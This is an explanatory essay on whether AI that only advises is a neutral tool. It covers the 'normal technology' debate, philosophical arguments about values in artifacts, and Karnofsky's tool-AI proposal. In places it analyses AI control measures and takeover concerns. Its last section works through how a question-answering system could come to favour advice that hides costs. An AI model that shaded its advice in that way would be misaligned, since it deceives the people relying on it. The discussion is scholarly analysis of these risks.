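# Is AI that only advises a neutral tool?

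## What the neutral-tool claim says and who makes it

Many AI systems only answer a question, predict an outcome, rank a list or recommend a course of action, and a person then decides what to do. For example, when someone reports a concern about a family to child protection services, software can score the risk of maltreatment from the family's records. A caseworker reads the score alongside the report and decides whether to send an investigator. The software cannot open a case, and the caseworker can ignore the score if she thinks it is wrong.

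People often say that an advisory system is a neutral tool with only the ordinary risks of technology. An advisory system outputs answers, predictions, rankings or recommendations but does not carry them out. It lacks executive autonomy, the ability to act in the world without a person approving each action. An agent, by contrast, chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. For example, an agent told to clear a backlog of reports might request school records, book home visits and close files.

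### Advice as a way of using a model

Advisory systems range from simple arithmetic to the most capable models on the market. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, draws on a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior to guide decisions about them, including in cases of child maltreatment and criminal risk. It reports that most of these tools rely on decades-old statistical methods and a small set of hand-picked variables.

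Whether such a tool only advises depends on how people set it up. An agency could connect the maltreatment score to its scheduling software so that any family above a threshold gets a visit. The score would then have executive autonomy, even though the model itself was unchanged. This change is even easier with a large language model, which can act on the answers it drafts once someone gives it tools and standing permission. As of December 2026, people widely use the leading models as agents, especially for writing software, so limiting one of them to advice is a choice made by whoever deploys it.

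In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan complained that companies treat an unattended agent as the same product as a collaborating one, only with the person removed. Unattended work needs a system that behaves the same way every time, whereas unpredictability may make a creative-writing partner better. He also reported that, in models released over roughly two years, accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. That is a practical reason to leave the decision with a person, but it doesn't settle how much deciding the person will do. Where someone must approve every output, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that in most settings either the review will become a formality or the system will lose out to a less safe competitor. A caseworker who has two minutes per report, and must justify in writing any departure from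 the score, still formally makes the decision but may do little of the deciding.

### Four claims in one

The phrase "neutral tool" bundles at least four claims:

1. The system has no values in it. Its developers had to choose what to predict and how many false alarms to accept for each missed case, but on this view those choices leave no moral content in the product.
2. It does not push the user's choice in any direction. The caseworker decides as she would have decided anyway, only better informed.
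3. Responsibility lies with the user alone. If the office wrongly investigates a family, or a child comes to harm, the caseworker answers for it, and the developer and the agency that bought the software do not.
4. Whatever risk remains is ordinary. Ordinary technology risk is risk that the usual means (testing, training, liability, regulation) can contain without new scientific breakthroughs.

Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. A score might rest on very contestable values but sway no caseworkers because they distrust it, while a bare measurement might sway them all. The law might hold a caseworker solely responsible for a choice that the score shaped. The claims about values, influence and responsibility can also all be false of a product that carries only ordinary risk. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in the early decades of the car, people did not regard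 safety as the manufacturer's responsibility. People later changed their minds, and cars were made safer by familiar means such as standards, regulation and better engineering.

The four claims also have different defenders. The philosopher Joseph Pitt has argued that tools are value-neutral. Holden Karnofsky used the idea of "tool AI" in an argument about safety, to describe a system that works out which action scores best and reports it to a user instead of executing it.

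### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the strongest current case that the remaining risk is ordinary, and they make it for AI in general, including agents. They call AI a "normal technology", which they mean as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription that people should treat it as a tool they can and should keep under control. A normal technology in this sense can have large effects, as electricity and the internet have, and its effects can be unpredictable. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they note that the harm some chatbots did by flattering their users surprised most observers. They also concede that "AI as Technology" would, in an ideal world, have been the better title.

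Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control starts from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Many people who worry about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) reason that AI systems will gain power as they become more capable, and that humans will then lose control. They think nobody can reliably keep capable systems from gaining power, so the remaining hope is alignment, the work of making a system act as its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep capable systems from gaining that power, and they write in the guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Engineers already know a good deal about how to do this. Computer security has the rule of "least privilege", under which each program gets only the access its task requires. Other fields use circuit breakers that halt a system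 past a set threshold, audits before release, monitoring during use, and designs that let a person reverse an action. Businesses have a motive to adopt these methods, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying, and regulators can cover the cases where that motive fails.

An advisory system looks like the easiest case for this argument because it has almost no privileges to restrict. Its one way around such limits is through the person who reads its output. Narayanan and Kapoor say control is much more tractable if fears of superhuman persuasion turn out to be unfounded, and they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The argument depends much more on this prediction for a system that only advises than for an agent with access to a bank account, which could also cause harm in other ways.

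They do not say that AI is neutral or harmless. Their list of likely harms includes entrenched discrimination, the loss of whole categories of jobs, and mass surveillance. But they blame these mostly on people and organisations who use AI for their own ends, and they compare hoping for a model that nobody can misuse to hoping for a computer that nobody can use for bad things. This comes close to the view that we can judge only how a tool is used.

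One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples fits that view badly. The software company Epic made a tool that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and left treatment to the doctors. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alerts. The developers had trained it on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that isn't available when the prediction is needed. The tool was therefore faulty before any doctor used it. The fault was fairly ordinary, and better auditing should catch faults like it, although Narayanan and Kapoor admit that auditing methods can't yet do so dependably.

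Social media is a harder example for them. A feed algorithm ranks posts and the user picks what to read, so it is an advisory system in the sense used here. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that market forces have arguably failed to align these algorithms with the public good and that regulators have been slow. They think this is partly because people can't trace harm to the product after years of scrolling, as they usually can after a car crash. A bad decision in a child-protection office is also hard to trace to the system that advised on it, because the file records a human judgement. So even an ordinary risk, one that known methods could contain, may go uncontained for a long time.

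The thesis explicitly excludes military AI, so nobody can cite it to defend advisory systems that recommend targets. It also does not cover what comes after the period it describes. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as recursively self-improving AI.

### The critics and the reply

The fullest published criticism comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) accepts control as a useful measure for the early years, while AI is close to human level. Beyond that, it argues, the comparison with everyday computer security fails, because good passwords keep out a petty criminal but do nothing against a national intelligence service. Anyone facing such an adversary has to consider loyalties as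 well as security measures. But the paper grants that if AI stays "minimally-intelligent and unagentic", ordinary controls "might work indefinitely".

For advisory systems, the critics' concession matters more than their attack. It clearly covers the maltreatment score. It does not obviously cover a very capable model that someone has confined to answering questions, because the critics limited the concession to systems that are both unagentic and minimally intelligent, and such a model meets only the first condition.

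In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer their critics point by point, saying that the two sides don't agree on what the dispute is about. Their critics treat recursive self-improvement as the central issue. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the main limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, in institutions, regulation and slow deployment, so a better technical design cannot remove them. They admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement succeeds.

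The two sides also disagree about how doctors use AI advice. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, and adds that the practice has mostly bypassed institutions. If so, hospitals' testing and training don't cover that advice. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. Much of the remaining use was clerical, such as transcribing dictated notes. The two surveys evidently measured different things, so neither figure refutes the other. The stronger part of the reply is that malpractice law and professional codes bind doctors no matter how they got the tool. But those rules don't protect patients who skip the doctor and ask the chatbot directly, a habit that AI Futures Project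 also describes.

Misuse raises a separate difficulty, because a system that only answers questions can still answer an attacker's questions. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson praised the original essay but was far less reassured about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They agreed that attackers need not wait for the slow adoption that delays AI's economic effects. They proposed building resilience through ordinary policy, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping schools and hospitals find security flaws in their own software, but admitted that the United States is not very good at carrying out such policy.

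In November 2025, members of both camps published their points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. According to a machine-written abstract, they regard alignment as unsolved and want to keep AI from controlling critical systems autonomously. If governments follow that advice, more of the important uses of AI will be advisory.

### A tool, but not a neutral one

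People can call AI a tool without calling it neutral. Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, argues in *AI is not an agent* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, that an agent must have forethought, intention and the capacity to reflect on itself, which machines currently lack. Her standard is much stricter than the engineering sense of "agent", and even software that runs unattended for days is a tool under it. Yet she also worries about the influence of such tools, warning that people may come to depend on them and on the logic built into them, and lose autonomy and privacy as a result.

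In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV denies that AI is a morally neutral tool. He signed it on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican released it ten days later. According to a news report of the same title by Hannah Brockhaus (2026), he holds that AI's design matters as well as its use. He asks developers as well as users to adopt shared standards of social justice, which shifts part of the responsibility from users to developers. Someone could agree with him on both points and still think the risk is ordinary.

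### What different kinds of evidence can show

Whether a score has values in it depends partly on what "having values" means. Philosophers can clarify that and expose bad inferences, but somebody has to examine the deployed system to learn how a particular score trades missed cases against false alarms.

The claim that advice does not push anyone is the easiest to test. An experimenter can give two groups the same cases, give only one group advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and compare their decisions. Such experiments measure influence over about an hour, often among volunteers with little at stake. Researchers who follow workers for months can detect slower changes, such as a loss of unaided skill, though other things also change in that time. Usage records and surveys show how often people hand over decisions in ordinary life, but not what they would have decided alone.

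Court rulings and statutes show who is legally responsible in one jurisdiction, which may not be who ought to be responsible. Reports of single cases, from a war or a prosecution, can show how advice led to an act and who was blamed for it. One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, but it doesn't show how often it happens.

Ordinary risk is the hardest part to test because it is a claim about which remedies will suffice, including for systems not yet built. Researchers can use a mathematical model to prove that a mechanism exists under stated assumptions, for example that announcing a prediction changes the outcome even though the system took no action. Only data can show whether those assumptions hold in a child-protection office. Alignment theorists can describe how a very capable question-answering system might cause harm that testing would miss,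 but they can't say how likely that is. A long record of testing and liability catching the failures of deployed systems would support the claim, at least for systems like those in the record.

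## Philosophical arguments about whether tools are neutral

In the philosophy of technology, the "neutrality thesis" is the claim that technological artifacts cannot embody moral values. If it is true, people can judge how someone uses a hammer or a risk score, but it makes no sense to call the hammer or the score itself morally good or bad. Many people outside philosophy take this for granted. Noam Chomsky reportedly said that a hammer doesn't care whether someone builds a house with it or crushes a skull, and the mathematician Hannah Fry has written that no object or algorithm is good or evil in itself. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) quotes them both and notes that few people defend the thesis explicitly. The clearest exception is Joseph Pitt, in a 2014 paper named after the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill".

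### Pitt's argument

In outline, Pitt argues as follows:

1. If an artifact embodies moral values, it must be possible to identify those values empirically from the artifact.
2. Nobody can identify moral values from an artifact in this way.
3. Therefore artifacts do not embody moral values.

Pitt supports the second premise by challenging readers to point to the value in the blueprint of a highway overpass. The overpass's height is one number among many, like the depth of the roadbed, and nothing on the page marks it as a moral matter. At the overpass itself, Pitt sees bricks and pavement, and asks of the values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?" He adds that people see different things in the same object. A university's football stadium may mean prestige to its president and a future career to its players, which makes it unclear whose values the stadium would contain.

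The challenge rests on Pitt's definition of a value as a person's or group's "endorsement of a preferred state of affairs" that motivates action. An overpass has no values in this sense, because it doesn't endorse anything and has no motives. If its architect is a racist, the racism belongs to the architect.

Pitt also has a fallback position, which bears directly on advisory systems. Miller points out in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* that Pitt's full conclusion is that artifacts either embody no values or embody them only in a trivial sense. The trivial sense comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner, who asked how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis. Suppose engineers have a cheaper way to cast a concrete ceiling. They can't work out from data alone how certain they must be that it is safe, because that depends on how much worse it is to approve an unsafe method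 than to reject a safe one. Pitt agrees that this is a value judgement. But he says people make such judgements in all their decisions, so calling the ceiling value-laden doesn't identify anything specific to technology.

The developers of a child-maltreatment score face Rudner's problem when they choose a threshold. If 50 of 1,000 reports concern a child in real danger, a low threshold might flag 200 families and catch 40 of the 50 cases, while a high threshold might flag 80 families and catch 30. The low threshold finds ten more children but wrongly flags 110 more families, and the developers cannot learn from more data whether finding those children justifies the additional false flags. Pitt could accept this and still say that the software is no more moral than the concrete.

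Miller replies that values in technology last, so they are not trivial. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled people, but doing so now would mean digging much of it up. Software can last too. In 2016, computers from the 1970s still controlled the American nuclear arsenal. The programmers of such systems have usually left, and their successors often can't explain why the code does what it does. Similarly, an agency could keep flagging families based on a threshold that nobody there remembers choosing.

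This reply works better for some choices than for others. An agency that notices a threshold can change it in an afternoon, since it is a single number. Changing what the software predicts is much harder. If the developers trained it to predict repeat reports about families because reports are easier to count than actual harm, the agency would need new data and a new model to correct that.

### Can a value be in a thing?

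Miller mainly objects that Pitt's definition begs the question. If a value is an endorsement, it follows by definition that material objects can't contain values, without any need to examine a blueprint. Miller proposes defining a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, which leaves open whether an object can contain one. This definition also doesn't link values to motivation. Miller thinks that link is a mistake, since a person can value the beauty of mathematics without wanting to do mathematics.

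Miller also rejects Pitt's first premise. Values in technology often work best when people don't notice them. City benches with high bars between the seats stop homeless people from lying down, but most passers-by see only armrests.

Heyndels agrees that the definition is circular but thinks Miller has attacked the wrong premise. People may overlook a value that they could find if they knew how to look. For example, someone who can't program couldn't tell from Twitter's code whether it boosts the owner's posts, but a programmer could. Heyndels's own correction to the definition is that a value is the thing people endorse, such as fairness or loyalty, and not their act of endorsing it.

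His own answer to Pitt starts from what an artifact is. Pitt describes an overpass as a physicist would, by its shape, mass and position. That description leaves out functions as well as values. A hammer can be a bad hammer and a car can break down, but a rock can't malfunction. To describe something as an artifact, people have to say what it is for, which they can learn from evidence. Historians study the records a designer left, and sociologists can discover functions nobody intended, such as a totem pole's role in strengthening a group's identity.

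An artifact's purpose can connect it to values, because people can approve or disapprove of that purpose. If a city puts spikes on a bench to keep homeless people off it, and that is mostly what the spikes do, Heyndels thinks the evidence justifies saying that the bench embodies a bad moral value. He also considers how people later use an artifact. If someone designed it for a bad purpose but people then mostly used it for good ones, the value it embodies could change.

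The step is less secure when the designer had no bad purpose. In a widely watched video, an HP camera followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Heyndels says that such a product goes against fairness because it contributes to social inequality, whatever its makers intended. A defender of neutrality can accept the test result and reply that "unfair" describes the camera's effects rather than the camera itself. The designer's purpose connects the bench to the value, but the camera has no such connection. Many complaints about advisory software resemble the one about the camera, since few developers set out to build a biased score.

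Miller has a stricter test. An artifact embodies a value if it performs a value-laden function, needs certain physical features to perform it well, and has those features for no other reasonable purpose. Suppose a maltreatment tool ranked families by how cheap they were to investigate, solely to save money. If Miller's test were extended from physical features to code, the tool would embody a preference for savings over safety. But most design choices have several reasonable purposes, so most would not pass.

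Heyndels and Pitt also disagree less about responsibility than their slogans suggest. Pitt worries that people who deny neutrality will blame machines for their own acts. Miller answers that claiming neutrality can also be an excuse, as when arms dealers say that they merely supply neutral tools. Heyndels holds that only humans can properly be blamed, and that talk of values in technology should remind its makers of what they are responsible for. So someone can reject the neutrality thesis and still hold the caseworker responsible, although it becomes harder to say that she alone is responsible.

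### Winner's two kinds of politics

The most famous example in this debate comes from Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), which predates Pitt's paper. Winner objected to the common advice to ignore the technology and look at the social and economic system around it. He thought the advice had some wisdom as a corrective to the idea that technology develops by itself and then shapes society, but he argued that artifacts can be political in two ways.

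One way a tool can be political is through a design that settles a public question. Robert Moses, who planned much of New York's road system, built unusually low overpasses across the parkways of Long Island. According to Langdon Winner, he did so to keep out buses, and with them the Black New Yorkers who depended on buses to reach the beaches. On this account, Moses could enforce segregation through the design without a council vote. Higher overpasses would have changed the parkways' political effect.

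Some technologies also require, or at least strongly favour, a particular form of organisation. Winner's example is the atomic bomb. It is so dangerous that any state that owns one, however democratic otherwise, needs a strict chain of command to control it, and a better design wouldn't remove that need.

Both ideas apply to AI that only advises. A ranking can determine which families get a visit without any public decision about who should. Calculating a maltreatment score requires records on a great many families, so some office has to collect and link those records even if every caseworker ignores the score.

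The Moses story may be false. Winner took it from Robert Caro's biography of Moses. In 1999 the sociologist Bernward Joerges challenged Caro's evidence, pointing out among other things that buses were not allowed on the parkways anyway. Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper also disputed the story that year.

Heyndels thinks the argument holds even if the story about Moses's overpasses is untrue. Pitt says that artifacts cannot embody values, which is a claim about every possible artifact, so one possible counterexample refutes it. Even if Moses did not build the overpasses for the reason the story gives, a planner could have.

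That is logically correct, but it also shows that the history could have settled little. Pitt could accept every detail of Winner's story and still say that the racism belonged to Moses, not the overpass. A reader who counts the overpass as a counterexample must already accept some account of how objects embody values, such as Heyndels's or Miller's. The facts matter much more when the question is about a real product, because an imaginary score can't show whether the one used in a particular office treats poor families unfairly.

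### What an object makes easy

Two other accounts are based on what people can do with an object and how likely they are to do it, rather than on finding a designer's values in it.

*Artifacts and affordances* (Tollon 2021) builds on the work of Michael Klenk, who was responding to Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes. They hold that an artifact embodies a value if someone designed it to serve that value and it can do so. Their example is a sea dike, which engineers design for safety. Klenk objects that if the designer's intention fixes the value, the value can't change when people start using the object for something else. He also objects that two engineers could make physically identical objects with different intentions, which would leave everyone else unsure which values the objects had.

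Klenk relies instead on affordances, which in the psychology of perception are the actions an object makes possible for a particular creature. A desk, for example, affords writing to an adult and shelter to a cat. He holds that an artifact embodies a value when it enables valuable actions. Affordances depend on the user as well as the object, but Klenk argues that they are still objective, since a chair affords sitting even when nobody sits on it.

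Tollon adds that some affordances matter more than others. A glass of water affords drinking to everyone, but only someone who is thirsty feels tempted to drink it. He therefore asks how an affordance relates to a person's concerns and how much force it has, meaning how strongly the design invites the action. Pension schemes are one example of this force. When Britain enrolled workers by default but let them opt out, participation among eligible private-sector employees rose by 37%, by Tollon's figures. Another of his examples is recommender systems, which can steer users towards harmful content.

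Force is a useful idea for thinking about advice. Suppose one office shows the maltreatment score as a small number at the bottom of the file, and another shows it at the top in red, beside an open investigation form. Both displays give the caseworker the same information and leave her free to disagree, but the second encourages her much more strongly to investigate. Without some measure of force, the affordance account would count too many objects as non-neutral, because nearly every object, even a paperweight that could be used to kill someone, makes some good or bad action possible.

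Miller disputes Pitt's remark that machines don't make anyone do anything. A wall makes people walk around it, and search engines change how their users form beliefs, though the users don't choose the change. New technology can also change what people ought to do. Judges once decided sprint races by eye, but soon after photo-finish cameras appeared, a responsible judge had to use one. By the same logic, once an office has a risk score, a caseworker who never looks at it may seem negligent.

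### Morrow's argument from costs

Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, argues against a different version of the neutrality thesis, according to which a new technology can have bad effects on balance only if its users have preferences that deserve condemnation or act out of ignorance. A defender of this version can admit that guns do enormous harm, as long as the harm always traces back to cruel, reckless or mistaken people.

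His main idea comes from economics. An invention lowers the cost of reaching some goal, where "cost" includes time, effort and discomfort as well as money. When one option becomes cheaper relative to the others, people tend to choose it more often, even if their preferences stay the same.

Morrow's example is Iris, who loves musical theatre and lives three hours from New York. Suppose a Broadway show is worth 10 points to her, a production at the local theatre around the corner is worth 6, and each hour of travel subtracts 1 point.

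| | Broadway | Local theatre | Iris chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old train, 6 hours there and back | 10 − 6 = 4 | 6 | Local theatre |
| Fast train, 2 hours there and back | 10 − 2 = 8 | 6 | Broadway |

The hours come from Morrow, and the points are only for illustration. The fast train doesn't force Iris to go anywhere or alter her tastes, but it still changes what she does, and anyone who knew her preferences could have predicted the change.

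Nothing bad happens to Iris, so Morrow needs cases in which the same mechanism does harm. One of his examples is industrial fishing gear, and it works just as well with advice instead of gear. Ten boats might share a fishery that can replace 100 tonnes of fish a year. Searching by experience, each crew catches about 8 tonnes a year, so the total is about 80 and the stock holds up. Then every captain gets an accurate forecast of where the fish are. The forecast doesn't catch any fish itself, and the captains are free to ignore it. With its help, each boat can land 15 tonnes, or 150 in total, and the stock begins to shrink.

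Suppose one captain sees the problem and limits himself to 10 tonnes. The fleet still takes 145 tonnes. He has given up 5 tonnes without saving the fishery, so next year he has little reason to hold back. After a few seasons the stock is so low that each crew lands 5 tonnes even with the forecast, less than it landed before anyone had the forecast. All the captains understood what was happening, and they wanted only to earn a living.

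Morrow's other kind of case involves impatience, the tendency most people have to give too much weight to immediate benefits. Television made evenings at home more entertaining, so it drew people away from learning an instrument or going to community meetings, even though those activities would have done them more good in the long run.

One objection is that these people do have a vice, either selfishness or impatience. Morrow answers that morality doesn't require people to make sacrifices that achieve nothing, and that impatience is usually a weakness, not a moral failing. And even if these were vices, almost everyone has them, so defending a technology because it would be harmless among saints is like defending a toxic insecticide by blaming human biology.

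This is a good argument against the version of neutrality that Morrow describes, but Pitt could accept all of it, because nothing in the example puts a value inside the forecast. Morrow undermines the claim that a tool does not push its user in any direction, and the claim that someone must have behaved badly whenever a tool does harm. His model also depends on people responding to incentives in roughly the way economists assume, which caseworkers may not do even when a score saves them an hour of reading.

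Morrow applies the model to an online service that gives accurate information about political candidates, a case very close to advice. If the information takes hours to understand, most voters won't bother, but well-funded interest groups will, and the service will give them more power. If it takes a few minutes, ordinary voters will use it too. Both versions could contain the same facts, so a designer who thinks only about accuracy would miss the difference.

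### Does ranking options count as having values?

The arguments so far apply to artifacts in general. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) offer one specific to AI, starting from Pitt's own account of values. Pitt connects values with decisions, because a person who holds a value prefers some outcomes to others and acts accordingly. A bridge doesn't do this, but an AI system can rank its options and pick the best. Swoboda and Lauwaert argue that if the ranking follows a moral standard, the system embodies that standard.

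Swoboda and Lauwaert require a machine to have an internal model of morality that sorts options into better and worse, so behaving well is not enough. A cash machine, for example, honestly reports a customer's balance, but only because its makers programmed it to display the right figure.

They cite as evidence Alexander Pan and colleagues' results from 134 text adventure games, in which the player often has to choose between moral and immoral acts. Pan and colleagues trained one software agent only to do well in the games. They gave another an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on people's everyday moral judgements. This model scored each possible action for immorality, and a bad score made the agent less likely to choose it. The agent with the conscience behaved better in ten of thirteen categories, including killing and stealing, and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing.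 Agents based on GPT-4 also behaved better in almost every category when instructed to be moral.

Swoboda and Lauwaert limit their argument to agents like these, which act without anyone in a position to step in. They say that when a system only informs people, its moral effects pass through a human, who can compensate for its moral incompetence.

This is a good reason to worry more about agents, but it doesn't show that a system has to be an agent to embody values. A human's ability to correct a ranking doesn't remove the standard that produced it. The artificial conscience is an example of a system that embodies values without being an agent. It takes a description of an action and returns a number, and it never makes a move in the game. By the definitions used here, it is an advisory system whose user is another program. It would have been the same system if Pan and colleagues had shown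 its scores to a human player instead. Swoboda and Lauwaert also blur the line between agents and advisers when they list agents that might "assist in judging, sentencing, and parole determinations", since a system that assists a judge is an adviser.

Ordinary recommenders rank options too. Suppose a tool for predicting child maltreatment estimates that family A has a 2% chance of severe harm to a child and family B a 20% chance of minor harm. These estimates alone don't rank the families. To rank them, the tool's developers must decide how much worse severe harm is than minor harm. If they count it as 50 times worse, family A scores 1.0 and family B scores 0.2, so A comes first. If they count it as five times worse, A scores only 0.1 and B comes first.

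The caseworker can compensate for a weighting she dislikes only if she can see it. If her screen shows the two probabilities, she can apply her own weighting. If it shows only that B ranks above A, she can't work out what the developers assumed, and may not know that they assumed anything. The same is true of options the tool leaves out. So the premise that a human can compensate depends on what the system displays and how much time the human has. Whether people do correct bad advice when they have the chance is an empirical question.

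A better defence of the restriction draws on another part of the same paper. Swoboda and Lauwaert say that a design is value-laden when it gives good reason to expect that using the technology will have effects in line with some value. An agent acts directly on its ranking, whereas a person who receives an adviser's ranking may do something else, so an observer can predict less from the adviser's design alone. But this difference is one of degree, and it depends on how often people follow the advice. If users accept 95 out of 100 recommendations, an observer can predict the outcome from a recommendation nearly as well as from an agent's choice.

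A defender of neutrality can object that ranking is not endorsing. A spreadsheet can sort hotels by price without preferring cheap ones. A recommender that ranks families likewise applies a standard someone gave it, and has no stake in which family comes first. Pitt defines a value as an endorsement that motivates action, so a sorted list doesn't contain one, however much moral thought went into the sorting.

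Given Pitt's definition, the objection succeeds, but it would also succeed against most agents. Swoboda and Lauwaert do not claim that their agents have consciousness or desires, and without these it is hard to see how the agents could endorse anything. Unlike a list, an agent pursues a goal, so someone who reads "motivates" very loosely could still distinguish the two. On Miller's definition, a value is any basis for ranking, so the weight of 50 in the maltreatment tool counts as one just as an agent's conscience does. Neither definition depends on whether the system or a person carries out the act.

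A simple score calculated from a family's records has no internal model of right and wrong, so by Swoboda and Lauwaert's standard it resembles the cash machine. A modern chatbot is different because its developers usually train it, with human ratings or written principles, to prefer some answers to others on moral grounds. When someone asks it whether to report a colleague, that training affects the reply, even though the chatbot won't make the decision.

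### From "not neutral" to "not ordinary"

Even if critics are right that the neutrality thesis is false, it doesn't follow that every AI system embodies values. The thesis is that no artifact can embody values, so rejecting it only means accepting that at least one can. Heyndels explicitly says that critics may accept some technologies as neutral. For example, a program that predicts the tides might be neutral, while a maltreatment score might not be.

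Defenders of neutrality could also retreat to the weaker claim that artifacts embody values, but that these values conflict and cancel out. Heyndels describes this claim without endorsing it, and doubts that anyone could calculate whether they do. An essay on the website of OEB, an education-technology conference, compares this kind of neutrality to a ball held still by opposing forces, which will roll as soon as one force grows stronger. Similarly, a recommender might look neutral because two departments had pulled it in opposite directions, but lose that balance if one department got a larger budget.

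The arguments against neutrality have another limit, which matters more for the claim that advisory AI carries only ordinary risk. Most of them use bridges, benches, dikes and trains as examples. If they succeed, they show that many technologies are, like the car, not neutral but still manageable by familiar methods. A city can take the spikes off its benches, and a regulator can set a fishing quota. Even rebuilding the New York subway for disabled passengers would take money and patience, but no new science. Non-neutrality therefore can't be what makes a risk extraordinary, and refuting Pitt completely would not refute the view of AI as a normal technology.

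Proving that something is neutral would not make the risk it poses ordinary. A large asteroid has no values in it, but the usual ways of controlling risks would not stop it.

Morrow rejects neutrality, but he says this does not by itself show that society should supervise inventors or make them liable for what their inventions do. The effects of a new technology are very hard to predict, and the threat of punishment could discourage useful work. Anyone who wants more oversight, or who thinks the usual kinds won't be enough, has to argue for that separately.

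Even if a tool isn't neutral, a critic needs a further premise about AI in particular to show that it isn't an ordinary tool. One possible premise is that known methods can't reliably find or correct the values in a very capable system. Swoboda and Lauwaert make a related point about agents: developers often leave open how an agent should reach its goal, so it may find a harmful route nobody thought to rule out. A critic would still have to explain how something similar could happen with a system that only answers questions.

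## Arguments about the safety of AI that only answers

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. The institute expected very capable AI to be an agent with goals, and was trying to work out how to give it good ones. Karnofsky complained that the institute had hardly considered AI that works as a tool instead. A reader later reposted this part of the critique for discussion as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

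### Printing a plan instead of carrying it out

Karnofsky's main example is Google Maps. It compares several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky thought that practically all software could run this way. IBM's Watson spoke its answers when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidates with their scores.

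He described a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating, from a fixed set of data, which action would score best on some parameter, such as travel time. The tool then reports that action to the user, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while the agent carries it out.

Karnofsky expected a tool to make mistakes, since it could misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. The program calculates results and then displays them, and neither step instructs it to bring about a high score in the world. A misleading display would therefore not help it do anything it is set up to do. He called it "a category error" to describe such a program as wanting something.

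He also answered some early objections. One was that a tool must go out and gather data, and he replied that it can work from the data it has and recommend collecting more. He said that people who wanted a tool to improve its own code could let it run for a set number of rounds and end up with a better tool. He also thought that anyone reckless enough to release an agent for the sake of power would ignore safety theory anyway, so the remedy was security. It seemed intuitively right to him that every intelligent system has two separable steps, but he said he was not highly confident of this.

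A commenter on the repost noticed an ambiguity in the first step. The program could predict what happens if people carry out an action, or what happens if the program prints it. Suppose a city asks how to reduce deaths from flooding, and the program considers three pieces of advice (the numbers are only for illustration):

| Advice | Lives saved if carried out | Chance the city carries it out | Average lives saved once printed |
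|---|---|---|---|
| Move 2,000 homes, cost stated | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Raise the river wall, cost stated | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| Move 2,000 homes, cost left out | 100 | 60% | 60 |

If the program scores actions as if people had carried them out, both versions of the plan to move homes score 100, and hiding the cost doesn't raise the score. If it scores what happens after it prints the advice, the misleading version scores higher. This requires only that the program compare possible answers by their effects, not that it wish to deceive.

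### Plans that people cannot check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that Karnofsky's tool sounded simple only because he had described it in English. Google Maps plans within a network of roads, but a program that plans over the whole world, for example to cure a disease, can't score every possible action, so it has to invent candidates. Its recommendation then depends on both the parameter it was given and the plans its search happens to find. Yudkowsky compared this to the Rubik's Cube, for which researchers needed about 30 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves and then to write a program that solves any position in 20. A planner that did better than humanity on such problems would have to be able to do original research.

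He also doubted that people could check the results. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a pawn move, the recommendation was based on a tree of billions of possible move sequences. A planner might recommend a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer, but no biologist could confirm by reading the sequence that the protein would fold as predicted. If the parameter omitted something people care about, they could do great harm by following the plan, even though the program had hidden nothing.

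This is a good objection to Karnofsky's hope that users could look over a tool's reasoning. It is less convincing as an argument that printing a plan is nearly as dangerous as executing it. Biologists can make the protein, try it in cells, then animals, then a few patients, and stop at any point. An agent that went straight to treating patients would bypass these ordinary safeguards. The safeguards protect people much less when a plan only works if everyone carries it out at once, or when the harm appears years later.

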